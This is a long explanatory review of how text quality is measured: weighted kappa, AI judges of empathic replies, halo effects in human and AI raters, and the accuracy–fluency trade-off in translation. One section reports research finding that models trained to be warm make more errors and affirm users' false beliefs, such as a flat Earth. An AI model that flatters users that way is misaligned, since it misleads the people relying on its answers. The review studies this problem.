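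Plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as a complete miss, just like a 1 against a 5. The study therefore used *quadratically weighted kappa*, which squares the distance between two scores:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

Suppose Ana gives four replies scores of 1, 2, 4 and 5, and Ben gives them 2, 2, 5 and 5. The squared differences are 1, 0, 1 and 0, which average 0.5. If we paired each of Ana's scores with each of Ben's, the average would be 5. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.5 / 5 = 0.90. Plain kappa is only 0.33, because Ana and Ben gave identical scores to half of the replies.

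The median weighted kappa between two experts was 0.58. Between the experts and Gemini, the judge used for the main results, it was 0.60, and between the experts and the crowdworkers 0.33. Agreement varied a great deal from question to question:

| Question | Two experts (median) | Experts and AI judge | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
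| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Self-oriented (Lend an Ear) | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Demonstrating understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Validating emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
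| Fluency (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

Experts agreed most on observable behavior, such as asking a question or giving advice. They agreed much less on whether a reply communicated understanding, which requires guessing what the writer grasped and how the reader would take it. The more the experts agreed with each other on a question, the more the AI judge tended to agree with them. This correlation across the 21 questions was 0.67, compared with only 0.17 for the crowd's agreement with the experts.

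Dismissing emotions was the clearest exception. The experts agreed moderately with each other on it, but Gemini's ratings barely agreed with theirs, and the other two judges did no better. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) says that AI models judge empathy almost as well as experts, which is true on average. But a company that relied on one of these three judges to catch dismissive replies would miss many of them. All three models are now old, so the company should first test a current judge on this behavior.

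The comparison also somewhat favors the AI judge. Kumar and colleagues compared the judge with the median of the three experts' scores, which smooths out individual differences, but compared the experts with each other in pairs. This helps explain why the judge agreed with the experts on interpretations more closely than they agreed with each other. The judge's prompt also included a long guide to empathic communication and three examples scored by experts. The experts had only a brief overview and no joint training, so they could probably agree more closely with practice.

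Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. Four crowdworkers each put the remark "we all wish things were different" into a different category. The EPITOME crowdworkers had up to an hour of training, but on explorations they still agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other.

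The choice of statistic matters for scales like these. Many studies treat the experts' median rating as the right answer and report an F1 score, which gives no credit for a near miss. By F1, individual experts did much better on EPITOME (63.9) than on Perceived Empathy (32.0). Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was lower on EPITOME (0.46) than on Perceived Empathy (0.60). F1 was lower on Perceived Empathy largely because a seven-point scale gives raters more chances to miss by one point.

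#### Experts or recipients?

Expert ratings may not be the right standard for every purpose. In the Perceived Empathy data, the people who had shared their stories also rated how the replies made them feel. On the six questions about feelings, their ratings agreed more with the crowdworkers' ratings (median weighted kappa 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11).

Perhaps experts penalize wording that ordinary people find comforting. Kumar and colleagues suggest instead that recipients and crowdworkers were both simply generous, since the recipients mostly gave scores of 5 to 7. Weighted kappa falls when one group scores consistently lower, but a correlation does not, so calculating both would help to decide between these explanations. Either way, expert ratings show whether a reply follows good practice, but an evaluator who wants to know whether people felt understood should ask them.

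### Does every question add information?

Raters can agree on two questions that both measure the same thing. To look for such overlap, Kumar and colleagues calculated *variance inflation factors* (VIFs) from the experts' scores. The usual method is to predict the scores for one aspect from the scores for the others by regression. If R² is the share of the variation that the prediction explains, then:

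VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

An aspect's VIF is 1 if the other aspects don't help to predict it, and 10 if they explain 90% of its variation. The study found VIFs above 10 for all three aspects in Empathetic Dialogues and for eight of the nine in Perceived Empathy. At face value, anyone who knew an expert's scores for empathy and relevance could predict the fluency score almost exactly.

That would be a striking result, but it depends on how the team ran the regression. The paper and its supplement include the thresholds and a chart of the values, but not the method. They don't include whether the regression had an intercept, the constant that lets it start from the average score instead of zero.

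An invented example shows how much the intercept matters. Four replies get these scores:

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Fluency | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Empathy and fluency are unrelated here, since replies that score 4 for empathy are as likely to score 5 for fluency as replies that score 5 for empathy. With an intercept, R² is 0 and the VIF is 1. Without an intercept, the regression predicts fluency as a fixed multiple of empathy, and R² is calculated from the scores' distance from zero instead of from their mean. Because every score is a 4 or a 5, the prediction then looks excellent, with an R² of (81 / 82)², or about 0.976, and a VIF of about 41.

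Some statistical software leaves out the intercept unless the user adds it. This would distort the results least where many scores are 0. EPITOME, whose scale starts at 0, was not one of the frameworks with very high values, which fits a missing intercept but doesn't establish what happened here.

The overlap in Perceived Empathy is still believable, because words like "validated", "affirmed" and "accepted" mean nearly the same thing. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) also supports this. Its participants rated replies on six similar statements, and their answers were consistent enough (a reliability of 0.95 out of 1) for the researchers to average them into one score.

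The result for Empathetic Dialogues is less certain. Fluency and empathy are different properties, so if experts did score them almost identically, a halo effect would be one likely cause. Kumar and colleagues published their ratings, so another team could repeat the calculation with an intercept and also report the ordinary correlations.

### Teaching people the six behaviors

In their 2026 study, Kumar and colleagues used Lend an Ear to train people. Each of 968 participants had three text conversations with an AI that played someone in trouble, for example after a job loss or a death in the family. Between conversations, participants received personal feedback from an AI coach, watched two short videos, did both or did neither. An AI judge scored all 2,904 conversations on the six behaviors.

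The AI coach raised the overall score by 0.98 standard deviations (about 2.9 points), and the videos raised it by 0.55 standard deviations. Among people who had only the coach, 21.6% improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 2.9% of people without training.

The two kinds of training affected the separate scores differently. The videos and the coach reduced unsolicited advice by similar amounts (0.56 and 0.57 standard deviations), but the videos increased encouragement to elaborate by only 0.20, compared with 0.59 for the coach. This pattern would be unlikely if the judge had based all six scores on one general impression.

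The coach taught the same behaviors that the judge rewarded, so participants might have learned to raise their scores without becoming better at supporting people. Two findings are evidence against this. Participants copied a full phrase recommended by the coach in only about 1% of conversations. The team also had 150 other people compare pairs of conversations and choose the more empathic one. These raters chose the conversation with the higher AI score 51% of the time when the scores differed by 1 point, 73% when they differed by 5 and 93% when they differed by 10.

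Small gains in the score are therefore hard for people to notice. Kumar and colleagues estimate that the coach's average gain of 2.9 points would lead an observer to prefer the later conversation about two thirds of the time, but their own fitted curve gives about 58%. No single behavior significantly predicted when people would agree with the judge, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the six matters most to people.

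The study also supports distinguishing between feeling empathy and expressing it. Participants' answers to two questionnaires about their own empathy explained less than half a percent of the variation in their scores. After their conversations, 87% said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the AI judge rated only 9% that highly. The judge may have been too strict, and participants may have felt or tried less because their partner was an AI. Even so, asking people whether they felt empathy clearly can't replace reading what they wrote.

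#### Scoring each turn

Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, adapted Lend an Ear to score each turn of a conversation. Their AI judge, gpt-oss-120b, reached a weighted kappa of 0.58 with the median expert once they averaged its scores over each conversation. They then compared the human supporters' messages with replies that a small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote at the same points in the same conversations:

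| Behavior | People | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Validating emotions | 1.98 | 3.78 |
| Encouraging elaboration | 1.62 | 1.64 |
| Demonstrating understanding | 1.47 | 3.20 |
| Giving unsolicited advice | 1.93 | 2.01 |
| Shifting the focus to oneself | 1.48 | 1.08 |
| Dismissing emotions | 2.29 | 1.05 |

With the scores for the last three behaviors reversed, the average is 2.90 for the human supporters and 3.75 for the model. However, the model was no better than the human supporters at encouraging people to say more, and it gave slightly more unsolicited advice. Some of its advantage may come from length, since its replies averaged 75 words, compared with 21 for the human supporters. The scores for dismissing emotions may also be unreliable, because AI judges matched experts poorly on that behavior in the earlier study.

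A conversation can be poor even if every reply in it scores well. Zhan and colleagues labeled the tactic used in each sentence, such as validating a feeling or giving advice. Human supporters repeated a tactic in their next message 27% of the time, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 did so 50% to 56% of the time. Longer replies contain more tactics, which makes repetition more likely by chance, but the models were also much more likely to use a tactic if they had used it in their previous reply. People were less willing to return to the more repetitive conversations, although the correlation was weak (−0.29).

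### Warmer models made more mistakes

A reply can score well for empathy and be wrong, like the pharmacy chatbot's kind advice to take two tablets. A training experiment suggests that this isn't just an occasional accident. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style, then trained five models from 2024 on the results: GPT-4o itself, two Llama models, one from Mistral and one from Qwen.

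The study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), contains the rewriting instructions. GPT-4o had to keep every factual detail, express empathy, validate the person's feelings, and write informally, as if to a trusted friend.

The team then tested the original and warm models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the model and the test. The warm models made more errors on all four tests, with average increases between 4.9 and 8.6 percentage points. Adding a personal remark to the question changed the size of the gap:

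| What the user wrote | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and a sign of deference to the model | 5.2 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The increases of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract are well above the average for any of the four tests, so 7.4 points is a better summary of the effect on ordinary questions. Warm models were also about 40% more likely to affirm a user's false belief. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down says that they think the Earth is flat. The original model's reply corrects them, while the warm model's reply expresses sympathy and affirms that the Earth is flat.

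Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but a gap of 7.0 points remained after correcting for length. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on one test. The team also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so training on new replies did not by itself cause the gap. Prompting models to be warm, without any training, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

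The experiment doesn't show that empathy necessarily reduces accuracy. "Warmth" included a chatty style and a sense of friendship, so empathic wording may account for only part of the effect. Other training methods might preserve both empathy and accuracy, for instance by rewarding both or including examples of kind disagreement. Current models might also respond differently.

Evaluators should measure accuracy separately from warmth, and should include questions from users who express worry and mistaken beliefs. A developer who checked the warm models only for warmth and on the standard knowledge tests would have seen warmth improve and accuracy barely change. The pharmacy should ask its chatbot each question about a leaflet twice, once plainly and once as a worried customer with a mistaken idea, and require both answers to meet its faithfulness threshold. Its empathy rubric should also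 distinguish feelings from beliefs. "It makes sense that you're worried" validates an emotion, but "you're right, two tablets will fix it" endorses a false claim and should get no credit for empathy.

### People rate AI replies higher but choose human ones

A high empathy score also doesn't mean that people want the reply's author to comfort them. Several studies have found that people rate AI-written support above human-written support. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 people compared replies to descriptions of personal experiences. The raters found the AI's replies more compassionate, even against those from trained crisis responders and even when they knew who had written each reply.

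Unlike those participants, people in three experiments by Wenger and colleagues could choose where their support came from. They pictured themselves in a situation, such as arriving to tell their father how much they care about him and learning that he has just died. They then chose a reply from one of two accurately labeled decks, "HUMAN" or "AI", and rated it on a seven-point scale.

| | Participants | Chose a human reply | AI replies rated higher by |
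|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 152 | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| Experiment 2 | 196 | 57.8% | 0.83 for empathy, 0.84 for feeling heard |
| Experiment 3 | 195 | 62.1% | 0.18 for empathy, 0.21 for feeling heard |

Wenger and colleagues call this the *AI empathy choice paradox*. The preference for humans was consistent but modest, since participants still chose the AI about four times in ten. In the first experiment, a quarter of participants chose the AI most of the time.

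The AI's advantage in ratings depended heavily on which human replies it was compared with. In the first two experiments, undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies. The third used replies that earlier raters had judged highly empathic, along with replies by crisis responders, and the AI's advantage nearly disappeared. Participants rated only replies they had chosen to receive, so people who dislike AI support are underrepresented in the ratings.

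Participants rated replies as more empathic when the replies seemed to have taken more effort, and in the first two experiments they thought the AI had tried harder than the human writers. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Wenger says it is unclear whether participants really perceived effort or answered as if the AI were a person. Cameron suggests that people may accept less skillful empathy from someone who knows them. The experiments could not test this because they involved strangers.

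Knowing who wrote a reply can also change how people rate it. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review, reports that people rate the language of AI replies as more empathic, but rate a text lower when they believe an AI wrote it. Evaluators who want to score only the wording should therefore hide the author from raters. A company deciding whether to offer a chatbot for emotional support needs a different test, in which people know they are talking to a chatbot and can choose a human instead. The result will depend on the alternative, because someone who would rather talk to a person may still use a chatbot when nobody is available.

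## Whether human raters keep the aspects apart

Separate scores are only useful if raters judge the aspects separately. In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported that people who rate others often let their general opinion of a person affect their scores for particular qualities, an effect he called a *halo*. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives his figures for 137 aviation cadets. Ratings of their intelligence correlated at 0.51 with ratings of their physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. Physique and intelligence are only very weakly related, so the first figure in particular looks too high.

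The same thing could happen with texts. A rater who likes the pharmacy chatbot's warm reply may score it well for faithfulness after only glancing at the leaflet.

### Two causes of correlated scores

Scores for two aspects can correlate strongly without a halo effect, because some systems are better at both. A large language model usually writes more fluently than a small one and also makes fewer mistakes, so even perfect raters would give it higher scores for both. Psychologists call this *true halo*, and use *illusory halo* for cases where a rater's impression of one aspect spreads to another.

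*Residual correlation* is an attempt to tell the two apart. The idea is to remove differences in general quality from the scores and see whether the rest still correlates. For accuracy (A), fluency (F) and some measure of general quality (Q), the usual formula is:

residual r = (r_AF − r_AQ × r_FQ) / √((1 − r_AQ²) × (1 − r_FQ²))

Suppose accuracy and fluency scores correlate at 0.7, and each correlates at 0.8 with general quality. After controlling for general quality, the correlation between accuracy and fluency is (0.70 − 0.64) / 0.36, or about 0.17, so general quality accounts for most of the original 0.7. If each aspect correlated with general quality at only 0.5, the remaining correlation would be (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60, and something else would have to explain it, possibly a halo effect.

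A suitable measure of general quality is hard to find. The raters' own overall score is a poor choice because it contains the same general impression, so the calculation removes the halo along with the real differences in quality. The average of the two aspect scores is worse. If a text scores 5 and 3, subtracting the average leaves 1 and −1. The two remainders are always opposites, so they correlate at −1 whatever scores the raters gave. Scores from a separate group of people avoid both problems, as long as the two groups don't share the same bias.

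Another option is to compare only texts from the same system. *TIQA* (2026) did something similar with ratings of computer-generated images that contain writing. Image generators' average scores for the quality of the writing and for the whole image correlated at 0.96. Some generators being better at both could explain that, but the two scores also correlated among images that one generator had made from the same prompt. This doesn't prove a halo effect, since garbled writing does spoil an image that consists largely of writing. Similarly, a badly garbled sentence often loses its meaning, so fluency and accuracy should correlate somewhat even if raters make no mistakes.

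### Adequacy and fluency in translation

Researchers have argued about this longest in machine translation. Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007), in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, examined how well this worked in a competition with systems from 15 groups. More than 100 people, including the competitors and other volunteers, spent 330 hours judging translations between English and four other languages. They used these scales:

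| Score | Adequacy: how much of the meaning comes through | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | All | Flawless English |
| 4 | Most | Good English |
| 3 | Much | Non-native English |
| 2 | Little | Disfluent English |
| 1 | None | Incomprehensible |

The scales for meaning and fluency overlap at the bottom, since an incomprehensible sentence can't convey much meaning. Raters also had no instructions on how to measure meaning or how many grammatical errors separate one fluency level from the next, so many made up their own rules.

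Agreement between raters was low, with a kappa of 0.25 for fluency and 0.23 for adequacy. Even when the same person scored a translation twice, kappa was only 0.54 for fluency and 0.47 for adequacy. Raters agreed more with each other when they ranked several translations of a sentence from best to worst, with a kappa of 0.37. Ranking was also faster, taking 20 seconds per sentence instead of 26.

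The adequacy and fluency scores were also closely related, with rank correlations from 0.71 to 1.00 across 12 combinations of language direction and text type. Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that people seem to have a hard time separating the two aspects and that the distinction "might be false". They recommended replacing the scales with rankings.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because each compares the average scores of only five to eight systems. A correlation of 1.00 for Spanish editorials translated into English means that seven systems ranked in the same order on both scales, which could easily happen if some systems were better than others overall. The averages also suggest that raters did distinguish the aspects. For English editorials translated into German, Saarland University's system scored 0.19 for adequacy and 0.27 for fluency on a normalized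 scale, while four of the other five systems scored higher for adequacy than for fluency.

#### The toy case

A correlation over many sentences can even hide the opposite relation within each one. Suppose two people translate an easy sentence and a hard one, and a careful rater scores the results:

| | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sentence, first translation | 5 | 4 |
| Easy sentence, second translation | 4 | 5 |
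| Hard sentence, first translation | 2 | 1 |
| Hard sentence, second translation | 1 | 2 |

The more accurate translation of each sentence is the less fluent one, so the correlation within each sentence is −1. Both aspects have a mean of 3 over all four translations. The products of the differences from the mean add up to 8 (2 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 1), and the squared differences add up to 10 for each aspect, so the pooled correlation is 8 / 10 = 0.8.

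The reversal, an example of *Simpson's paradox*, occurs because the sentences differ in difficulty. Subtracting each sentence's average from its scores leaves only differences of 0.5, which correlate at −1. An evaluator who saw only the pooled figure might wrongly conclude that this rater confused the aspects.

#### The same pattern in real translations

Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, argue that this explains why accuracy and fluency have seemed inseparable. One of their examples is the sentence "I issued you a refund of the book", which three systems translated into German with different verbs:

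| Verb | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| *gab* ("gave") | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| *habe ... ausgestellt* ("have issued") | 24.3 | 24.7 |
| *stellte ... aus* ("issued", in a tense typical of formal writing) | 25.0 | 23.0 |

The scores come from error annotations. Each aspect starts at 25 points and loses 5 for each major error, 1 for each minor one and 0.1 for each punctuation error. Mistranslations and wrong terms count against accuracy, while grammar and style errors count against fluency.

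Lim and colleagues analyzed two human-annotated collections, one of machine translations from the annual WMT competitions and one of translations by Russian learners. They dropped sentences with fewer than four different translations. In both collections, for most of the remaining sentences, accuracy and fluency correlated negatively across the sentence's translations.

Pooling the sentences gave a correlation of 0.39 for the machine translations but −0.09 for the learners' translations. The paper describes both results as Simpson's paradox, but only the machine translations show a clear reversal from negative to positive. Lim and colleagues suggest that a ceiling effect may have hidden a positive correlation for the learners, since 71% of the learners' sentences had the maximum score for accuracy and 64% for fluency.

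They also estimated both aspects with a translation model. Fluency was the probability of the translation, p(y), and accuracy was the probability of recovering the original sentence from it, p(x|y). By the rules of probability, the product of these two is proportional to p(y|x), the probability of the translation given the original:

p(y|x) ∝ p(x|y) × p(y)

If a translator considers only good translations, p(y|x) is about equally high for all of them. The product p(x|y)p(y) is proportional to p(y|x), so it is also nearly constant, and a translation with a higher p(x|y) must have a lower p(y). Considering only good translations is therefore enough to produce a trade-off, because those that are poor on both counts are left out.

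The model's estimates showed a trade-off for most sentences, and the pooled correlations were between 0.63 and 0.69 in three collections. Sentence length probably contributes to the pooled figures, since a long sentence tends to have a low probability in both directions. The model also doesn't explain the human results very well, since sentences with a strong trade-off in its estimates were no more likely to have one in the human scores (correlations of 0.00 and 0.02).

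The human scores show that accuracy and fluency can move in opposite directions, so the distinction between them is real. It is unclear whether the raters in the 2007 competition kept the two apart, because they gave two general impressions of each sentence instead of marking errors.

Scoring translations by marking errors may create some of the trade-off. An annotator usually assigns each error to one category, even if it damages both meaning and style. If every translation of a sentence had exactly one minor error, each would score 24 for one aspect and 25 for the other, and the correlation between the two scores would be −1 as long as both kinds of error occurred. Still, raters who mark errors have a reason for each deduction, unlike raters who give two scores based on general impressions.

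#### How many qualities do readers notice?

Another way to look for a halo is to ask raters for many scores and count how many different things those scores measure. In *Perceptual Quality Dimensions of Machine-Generated Text with a Focus on Machine Translation*, Macketanz, Naderi and colleagues (2022) had German-speaking crowdworkers rate 45 machine-translated sentences on 20 pairs of opposites, such as "precise" and "vague". The crowdworkers did not see the English originals. The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying qualities that could explain the correlations among the scores.

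They removed 12 word pairs that overlapped with others or were not specific enough, including the pair "fluent" and "non-fluent". The remaining eight formed four groups, which they called precision, complexity, grammaticality and transparency. Precision accounted for 53% of the variation in the scores and the other three together for 27%. Manakhimova, Macketanz and Möller report a similar split for summaries (54% and 28%) in *Quality of Experience of German Machine Translation and Automatic Text Summarization*, although three of the four groups were different.

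A halo effect would produce one large factor like this, but so would real differences in quality, and the team had chosen translations from good, middling and bad systems. The smaller factors suggest that readers noticed more than one aspect of the translations. When Manakhimova and colleagues repeated the study with only one pair of opposites for each group, the new scores correlated with the old ones at about 0.8. The scores are therefore fairly stable, but a stable general impression could explain part of that stability.

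### Experts and crowdworkers on the same summaries

SummEval allows a more direct comparison because experts and crowdworkers scored the same texts under the same instructions. Fabbri and colleagues took 100 news articles and had 16 systems summarize each one. Five crowdworkers and three experts scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four aspects:

- **Coherence:** the summary is well organized and builds from sentence to sentence.
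- **Consistency:** the article supports every statement.
- **Fluency:** the individual sentences have no grammatical or formatting errors.
- **Relevance:** the summary contains only important information from the article.

The experts had all written about summarization, two in conference papers and one in an undergraduate thesis. Each crowdworker had at least 10,000 accepted tasks.

Even so, the two groups' average scores had a correlation close to 0. The crowdworkers gave these averages to three summaries of the article about the palace guard, including the two with opposite faults discussed earlier:

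| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary without faults | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| "Manhole" summary (wrong facts) | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| "Camera" summary (repeated words) | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The experts gave the first summary 5 on every aspect, and their scores for the other two differed by as much as 3.3 points from one aspect to another. The crowdworkers' scores for any one summary differed by at most 0.8. The repeated words in the camera summary lowered the crowdworkers' average for fluency by 0.6 compared with the faultless summary, which is reasonable. But the repetition also lowered their averages for consistency and relevance by 0.6, although the experts found no factual errors in the summary.

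This looks like a halo, and Fabbri and colleagues also suggest that overall quality biased the crowdworkers' separate scores. With five raters, however, a difference of 0.6 can come from three people who each took off one point. The crowd's scores for different aspects weren't always close together, either. The human-written summary of one article about a footballer ended with an invitation to click for more Manchester United news. The crowdworkers gave it 3.0 for fluency and 4.4 for relevance, while the experts gave it 5.0 and 2.3. A halo doesn't explain that difference, but the crowdworkers may have misunderstood the aspects or read carelessly.

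The experts clearly told consistency and fluency apart in the manhole and camera summaries, but their system averages hide this. Over the 17 systems and variants in the published results, the average scores for the two aspects correlate at 0.97, largely because two weak systems did badly on both. Applying the 2007 translation study's reasoning to this correlation would lead to the wrong conclusion that the experts couldn't tell the aspects apart.

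#### When agreement drops to zero

Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond N-Grams*, first tried SummEval's four aspects for rating summaries in languages other than English. Agreement was close to zero. They concluded that annotators struggled to distinguish the aspects, so they used only two, coherence and completeness. In the final study of eight languages, alpha averaged 0.40 for coherence and 0.47 for completeness.

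The low agreement may be due to similarity between the summaries as well as confusion between the aspects. Scores in an earlier round of rating were closely bunched, and as with fluency, agreement falls when texts hardly differ. For the final study, the team deliberately damaged a third of the summaries, for example by reordering sentences or replacing names. This made good and bad summaries easier to tell apart, so the improvement can't be credited to the shorter list of aspects alone.

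The summaries came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. In every language, whichever model ranked higher for coherence also ranked higher for completeness, and Mondshine and colleagues mention a halo effect as a possible cause. But one model may really have been better on both aspects in a given language. A stronger test would check whether damaging one aspect also lowered the score for the other. Their published ratings could be used for this, but with some care, because one way they damaged completeness was to insert an unrelated sentence, which also interrupts the flow.

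### A confident tone hides mistakes

Experiments that change one property of a text can separate true from illusory halo better than correlations can. Hosking and colleagues ran two such experiments with crowdworkers who marked errors.

In the first, raters saw a request with two texts, one of which had been written for a different request. They correctly judged that text irrelevant. They also reported more false statements in it, although the instructions told them to judge truth regardless of the request, and more self-contradictions, which should not depend on the request either. They did not report more repetition or formatting errors, so their bad impression affected some judgments and not others.

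Part of this may be a misunderstanding. If a request is about a kettle and the text accurately describes a toaster, a rater could reasonably think the text is false as a description of the kettle. This explains ratings of self-contradiction less well, because a rater can check whether a text contradicts itself without knowing the request.

In the second check, the researchers varied tone by telling language models to answer either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and uncertainly. They hid these instructions from the raters. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, and another rated how assertive the texts were. The researchers also checked 300 texts for each type of error themselves, because changing the tone might change the actual number of errors.

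Crowdworkers missed more factual errors and misrepresentations of the request in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts with a normal tone, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong. These comparisons exclude refusals, which were much more common with the cautious instruction (24% against 3.5%).

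Complex language didn't have the same effect. The crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors hardly changed with complexity, although the researchers found fewer errors in the more complex texts. The researchers' labels are not a perfect standard, since the researchers knew what the experiment was about. Still, the result is a reason for serious caution about relying on crowdworkers to check facts. Crowdworkers would probably judge the pharmacy chatbot's breezy advice to take two tablets as more accurate than a hesitant but correct reply.

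### What expertise, training and definitions improve

Expertise seems to help raters match a fault to the right aspect. In SummEval, both groups had the same definitions, but only the experts' scores clearly reflected the different faults in the summaries of the guard's fall. We can't infer from this how large the advantage is in general, because only three experts took part and the researchers chose the examples to illustrate the difference.

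In the first round of SummEval, the experts agreed with one another less than the crowdworkers did, with an alpha of 0.41 against 0.49. The experts then re-examined scores that were more than 2 points away from a colleague's, while able to see each other's scores, and their alpha rose to 0.71. The second round surely corrected some oversights, but it may also have drawn the experts toward the majority. They still disagreed most about relevance and coherence.

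Raters can agree closely without keeping the aspects apart. If five people liked the same summaries and based every score on that impression, they would agree perfectly on all four aspects, and three of the four scores would be redundant. An evaluator therefore has to check whether raters agree on each aspect and whether different faults affect different scores.

Clear definitions can prevent some mistakes, such as counting an irrelevant text as false. They would also have helped the raters in the 2007 translation study, who had to guess what separated a 3 from a 4. But the crowdworkers in SummEval had written definitions, and their scores still did not correlate with the experts'. A rater with clear definitions can also miss a false claim that sounds convincing.

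Hosking and colleagues expect precise instructions, several examples and a trained group of annotators to only partly reduce the halo. None of these studies compared trained raters with untrained ones, so we can't tell from them how much training would help. In the empathy research, crowdworkers given up to an hour of training still did not reach the experts' level of agreement.

Having raters mark individual errors probably works better than asking them to keep two impressions separate, but it costs much more. As a compromise for translation, Lim and colleagues suggest adding independent accuracy and fluency scores to the cheaper method that recent WMT competitions used, in which raters gave one overall score.

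If raters still can't distinguish two aspects, an evaluator can combine them, as with the empathy questions whose answers nearly coincided. This loses some information. In the study by Mondshine and colleagues, for example, "coherence" covered both grammar and readability, so a low score could reflect a problem with either.

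## Whether AI judges keep the aspects apart

An AI judge, like a human rater, can agree well with other raters even if it bases every score on one general impression. Researchers therefore use two other tests to check whether a judge distinguishes the aspects.

In a *correlation test*, researchers have a judge score many texts and calculate the correlations between its scores for different aspects. Correlations well above those in careful human scores suggest a halo effect. The test is easy to run, but high correlations can also reflect real differences in quality, as they can with human raters.

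In a *damage test*, researchers make a text worse in one aspect and have the judge score it again. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot writes, "Don't be hard on yourself. Skip the missed tablet and take the next one at the usual time." A researcher changes "Skip the missed tablet" to "Take two tablets now". The reply is as fluent and kind as before, so only its faithfulness to the leaflet should fall. Three judges might score the changed reply like this:

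| | Faithfulness | Fluency | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reply, all three judges | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Changed reply, judge that separates the aspects | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Changed reply, judge with a halo | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Changed reply, judge that misses the error | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The test only works if the damage is confined to one aspect, so researchers need people to confirm which aspects a change affects.

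### The first large damage test

In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues first had GPT-3.5 score the SummEval summaries and tested how closely its scores for different aspects were correlated. The correlations were mostly much stronger than those between the experts' scores for different aspects. GPT-3.5's scores for one aspect sometimes even matched the experts' scores for another aspect better than their scores for the same one. This may be partly due to a ceiling effect in the human scores.

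They then ran a damage test with 11 aspects and 1,000 short texts: summaries of news and conversations, paraphrases, and descriptions of data. GPT-4 had written or revised most of the texts, and the undamaged versions scored about 5 out of 5 on every aspect. They damaged each text in 18 ways. They used simple rules for four of the changes, such as swapping sentences, and had GPT-4 make the other 14 after showing it ten handwritten examples of each.

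In one of the texts, Josh wants to buy a tablet, and his friend Brian tells him that other brands are better than Apple and that a Samsung would be cheaper. The version with a conflicting fact is still written in good English, but in it Brian says that Apple is the best brand and that Josh should avoid Samsung "at all costs".

GPT-3.5 wrote a short analysis before each score from 1 to 5, so the largest possible drop was 4 points. These are some of the average drops:

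| Change to the text | Aspect it targets | Drop in that aspect | Fluency | Coherence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | Grammaticality | 3.65 | 3.27 | 1.16 | 0.69 |
| Conflicting fact | Non-contradiction | 3.68 | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.49 |
| Invented details | Non-hallucination | 2.17 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 1.01 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | Coherence | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
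| Deleted sentence | Informativeness | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Some scores should fall together because the aspects overlap. The study's definition of fluency includes grammaticality, and its definition of faithfulness includes the absence of both contradictions and invented details. But a conflicting fact lowered all 11 scores by at least 2.5 points, including fluency by 2.80, and it shouldn't make the sentences that much less fluent. Anyone who saw only the fluency score would have thought the text was badly written.

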